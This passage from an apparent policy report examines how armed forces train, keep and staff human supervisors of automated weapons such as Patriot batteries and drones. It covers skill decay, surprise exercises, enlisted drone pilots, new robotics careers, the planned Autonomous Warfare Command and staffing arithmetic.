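It is fair to blame operators for ignoring a warning only if they were trained to recognise it. That training has to replace some of the practice operators used to get by doing the job themselves, the difficulty Bainbridge pointed out.

### Why a supervisor may need more skill

Suppose an air defence operator identifies 1,000 tracks a year by hand, and 20 of them are odd. The other 980 are easy, but the operator learns from them what ordinary aircraft look like. If a computer takes over the 980, the supervisor judges only the 20 odd ones, without that experience.

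Hawley and colleagues cite a 1984 study of factories by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which found that automation often increased the need for conceptual skills. Operators may also have to learn two ways of working, because they need to run the system by hand when the automatic mode fails. Experts also recover their grasp of a situation faster after an interruption. In the earlier example of a drone about to attack a lorry, the operator took 60 seconds to stop it, including 35 seconds to work out what was wrong. An expert who needed only 15 seconds for that step would stop the drone in 40.

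Supervisors need less of some older skills. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, contrasts the Reaper, which pilots flew with stick and rudder, with the largely automated Global Hawk, which a person directs by keyboard and mouse. Manual flying skill matters much less on the Global Hawk. If a drone can circle when something goes wrong, a moderately trained person can probably supervise it. Extra expertise matters most in jobs like missile defence, where failures develop quickly and waiting is dangerous.

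### What drills leave out

Drills teach a crew to respond to a particular sign with a particular action. Hawley and colleagues think this is a good way to teach soldiers to set up a launcher or pack it for a move, but a bad way to teach them to fight an air battle. They divide what a crew must know into the facts and rules, how to decide what to do, and which buttons to press to do it. Patriot training covered the facts and rules in classrooms and the buttons in simulators, but spent little time on deciding what to do.

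*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) explains why this matters using psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide under pressure. Experts usually recognise a pattern, recall what worked before and quickly imagine whether it would work now, rather than listing and comparing options. An experienced operator who sees the symbol for a missile might notice that the track is slowing and descending towards a friendly airfield, as returning jets do. An operator who has only practised firing at that symbol has no other pattern to compare the track with.

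Hawley and Mares want two stages of training. Crews would first build *routine expertise* on cases where everything is what it appears to be, and then *adaptive expertise* on confusing ones. Specialists they interviewed often called the entry-level Patriot certificate a "learners permit". An Army board that investigated the 2003 shoot-downs considered the system "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard".

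The second stage takes years. Hawley and Mares cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. One US Patriot battalion expected crews to earn its highest certificate within 270 days of arriving. Working eight hours a day, five days a week, a crew would get about 1,540 hours of practice in that time, less than a third of Norman's figure, though a soldier's earlier schooling would also count.

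| Job | Time to prepare |
|---|---|
| US Patriot crew, entry-level certificate | Up to 180 days in the unit |
| US Patriot crew, highest certificate | Up to 270 days in the unit |
| US air traffic controller, long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |

Norman's figure is a rule of thumb. The comparison suggests that other organisations with similar work concluded that nine months was too short, but it does not show that Israeli officers make fewer mistakes.

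### A career in three stages

Hawley and colleagues base a training sequence on Sheridan's nested loops. A soldier would train first to monitor the system and intervene, then to learn from its behaviour and teach it, and finally to plan. The training would extend over a career, and soldiers would work for a period in each role before taking the next course. A drone supervisor might begin by watching searches and taking over when one goes wrong. Later, as a sergeant, the same person could study why searches missed vehicles and change the software's settings. A planner with that experience would have a good idea of which searches to leave to the machine.

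A weakness of this sequence is that it puts beginners in the job that leaves the least time to think. Someone who has never written an identification rule may also struggle to notice when the computer is applying one badly. Hawley and colleagues partly address this by recommending manual training before automatic training, which gives people something to compare the computer with. But they derived the sequence from Sheridan's diagram and did not test it against other ways of arranging a career.

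The sequence also depends on keeping people in the job. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army still moved Patriot operators to other work before they became truly proficient. Training in how to work as a crew may reduce the harm from this turnover. Hawley and Mares report Army research on aircrews in which such training worked as well as keeping the same crew together. It could be especially useful to supervisors, because automation gives crew members fewer reasons to talk to each other, and their coordination can suffer.

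### Exercises that teach when to doubt the machine

After the Patriot shoot-downs, the Defense Science Board asked for training with "unbriefed surprises". Without telling the crew, an instructor might put a friendly jet with a failed transponder into a simulated air battle and have the computer label it a missile. The crew can look up the computer's evidence for the label, check whether the track follows a return corridor for friendly aircraft, or call a neighbouring battery. Afterwards the instructor goes through what each person saw and explains which clue should have made them doubt the label. Hawley and Mares consider this review essential, because people learn little from an exercise if nobody tells them why they were wrong.

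The crew should then face a real missile on a similar path. Otherwise, they may learn only to distrust the computer, which can be as harmful as trusting it too much. Instructors therefore need to count both the attackers a crew lets through and the friendly aircraft it shoots down.

Hawley and Mares estimate that a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees. By then they recognise its surprises and rely on what they remember of the exercise instead of responding as they would in battle. At that rate, a crew that trains every week would need about 18 new scenarios a year.

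The frequency of failures is harder to get right. If the real computer is wrong once in 1,000 tracks, a realistic exercise would hardly ever include an error. Trainers therefore have to add errors, and crews may come to expect one in every session. Telling crews the true rate and running some sessions without any computer errors should help. But instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and crews may assume that the faults they have practised are the only ones that can occur.

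### How fast skills fade

Hawley and Mares quote the Patriot battalion as calling air battle skills "highly perishable", but do not say how quickly the skills fade. They recommend repeating the basics if more than about a month passes between a soldier's schooling and training with a crew.

Military researchers have measured how skills fade in simpler work. In an experiment published in 1982, Joel Schendel and Joseph Hagman taught Army reservists to take apart and reassemble a machine gun, and tested them eight weeks later. Reservists who had received either extra practice at the start or a refresher after four weeks remembered the procedure better than those who had received neither. The extra early practice worked about as well as the refresher. Army researchers who tested reservists recalled for the 1991 Gulf War found that job skills faded mostly within the first six months away.

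A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 articles on how military and civilian skills decline without practice. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed worse than about 92 per cent of people had before the break. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Many of the studies tested people who had only recently learned a task, so experienced people would probably lose less.

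The closest evidence on how quickly a weapon supervisor loses the ability to take over comes from airliners. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a study of 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

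Sixteen pilots is a small sample, but the result agrees with Arthur's review. It also suggests that an hour of flying a drone by stick in a simulator may exercise the skill that least needs practice. A drone supervisor might gain more from practising how to find the aircraft's position after the map fails, and a Patriot crew might gain more from identifying tracks with the computer's labels hidden.

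### Officers, enlisted pilots and new specialists

As machines take over the flying, armed forces must reconsider who is qualified to be a pilot. In 2015, all the US Air Force's drone pilots were officers, while enlisted airmen operated the sensors. *Enlisted pilots?* (Losey, 2015) describes the argument over letting enlisted airmen fly. General Mark Welsh, the head of the service, had no doubt that they could, but asked whether they would resent earning less than officers for the same job. Chief Master Sergeant Matthew Caruso of Air Force Special Operations Command said the service had not resolved the legal issues of letting enlisted airmen drop weapons. Another senior sergeant, Victoria Gamble, said the Air Force had used enlisted pilots in earlier shortages and needed them again.

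*The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020) reports that the Air Force announced later that year that enlisted airmen would train on the Global Hawk. This avoided Caruso's question because the Global Hawk carries no weapons. The Army already had enlisted soldiers flying its armed Gray Eagle drones, so the objection came more from the Air Force's traditions than from any general rule that only officers could do the job.

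The Air Force was short of drone pilots. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2019 that the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots had risen 76 per cent since fiscal 2013, while its requirement for fighter pilots had stayed about the same. Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020) reports that the service met its target for new drone pilots in only one year from fiscal 2015 to 2019. Its main combat command expected to replace 30 per cent of its drone pilots each year, which means a pilot stays for about 40 months on average. If drone pilots needed the 31 months of preparation that Israel gives its Patriot officers, the Air Force would get about nine months of fully qualified work from each.

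The services have since created careers for people who work with robots. The Navy introduced a robotics warfare specialism in February 2024 and called its first group "small and selective" (Correll, 2024, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*). On 2 October 2026, the Army's first ten robotics technicians graduated from a 19-week course. *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that candidates went through interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of basic coding, software and robotics. The technicians' main job is to advise commanders on how to use robots. In the final exercise, they had to design, print and program a robot in field conditions (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*).

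These tests are suited to choosing people who will adapt machines and explain them to a commander. They may be less useful for choosing people to watch a screen, who need to notice a rare fault after hours without incident. The new technicians will also be scarce for some time. The Army's acting secretary has ordered posts for them in "all applicable Army units", but at ten graduates every 19 weeks, training 100 would take more than three and a half years.

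An Army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute wants a similar specialism for soldiers who use small drones, many of whom now operate them on top of another job. The officer would select them for technical curiosity and sound judgement, train them in "disciplined skepticism" towards the software, and keep them in frontline units, as the infantry does with its mortar crews, so that company commanders have help on the spot. But if only the specialists understand how the software fails, the commander can't tell when their advice is wrong. The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* describes a three-week pilot course at Fort Benning that addresses this problem by having officers and sergeants plan a defence and then an attack with robots in their force.

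### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*.

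Vincent reports that at the start of December officials had approved the command's mission, but it had no permanent commander and still needed authorisation from Congress. Under a memo of 30 November, the planning team had to send the president a choice of commander by 7 January. The memo also set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics careers. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

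The day after Hegseth's speech, the Army ordered the creation of its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). Two headquarters could end up setting different standards for the same soldiers.

A joint command could do a lot for supervisors by setting common qualifications and telling every service about failures that one of them finds, so that a Navy crew hears about a fault in an Army drone before meeting it in combat. However, the mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and doesn't mention training the people who will supervise them. The instructions on careers may therefore matter more to supervisors than the choice of commander.

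### Whether autonomy saves people

In 2011, the Los Angeles Times reported an Air Force estimate that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people. Most of them maintained the aircraft, launched and landed it, or analysed what it recorded. The article gave a figure of fewer than 100 people for an F-16 fighter, but that was for a single mission, which usually lasts hours rather than a day.

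Few of the 168 people would have been at the controls. A unit needs 24 × 7 / 40 = 4.2 people on a 40-hour week to fill one seat at all hours, or about five allowing for leave, illness and training. The pilot's and sensor operator's seats together would therefore take ten people. If new software let one pilot fly four Predators, the number of pilots needed for the four drones would fall from 20 to five. That would cut the pilots by three-quarters, but the total workforce of 672 by only about 2 per cent.

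Official staffing levels can be set too low. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: RPA Operations Undermanned, Overstressed* reports an earlier audit that found the Air Force had not counted all of drone units' tasks when setting their staffing levels. In 2020, GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* found that the service still had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its targets, and that shift work and the intensity of operations were straining the crews it had.

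The next table gives the full headcount of an invented unit that keeps ten small drones searching around the clock. It assumes five people for each post, except for data staff, who work only during the day.

| People needed | One operator per drone | One operator for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 50 | 5 |
| Analysts who check what the drones find | 0 | 15 |
| Maintainers and battery changers | 30 | 30 |
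| Communications staff | 5 | 10 |
| Data and software staff | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **85** | **64** |

The number of operators falls by 90 per cent, but the total number of staff falls by only a quarter. When each operator flew one drone, they also checked its video, and people still have to do that work after software takes over the flying. The one remaining operator may also need more relief than the original ten, because people monitor a quiet screen poorly after about half an hour. If two supervisors take turns during each shift, that position needs ten people instead of five, and the total rises to 69.

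Adding drones can increase the number of detections that people must check. The Modern War Institute article describes one processor that could take in up to 20 sensor feeds at a launch site, and hundreds of feeds across a brigade. If 200 feeds each produce one doubtful detection an hour, and a person needs three minutes to check each one, the brigade needs ten analysts on duty at all times, which means 50 people to cover the whole week.

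Larger savings would have to come from the bigger groups. Drones that fly only once need no maintenance between flights, and software that reliably discards empty video could reduce the number of analysts. Data workers can also serve many units. If 200 people label images for 100 units, that is only two per unit, though they may work for a contractor and not appear in the army's count.

The best case for autonomy is that it can reduce the number of people needed per successful attack, even if it requires more people per drone. Suppose a unit of 20 people launches 20 attack drones a day, and guidance software raises the success rate from 15 to 75 per cent, roughly the improvement reported from Ukraine. Successful attacks rise from three a day to 15. Even if the software requires ten more people, the number of people per daily success falls from about seven to two. An army at war will probably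 use that gain to attack more targets instead of sending soldiers home, and it will need people to check the additional targets.
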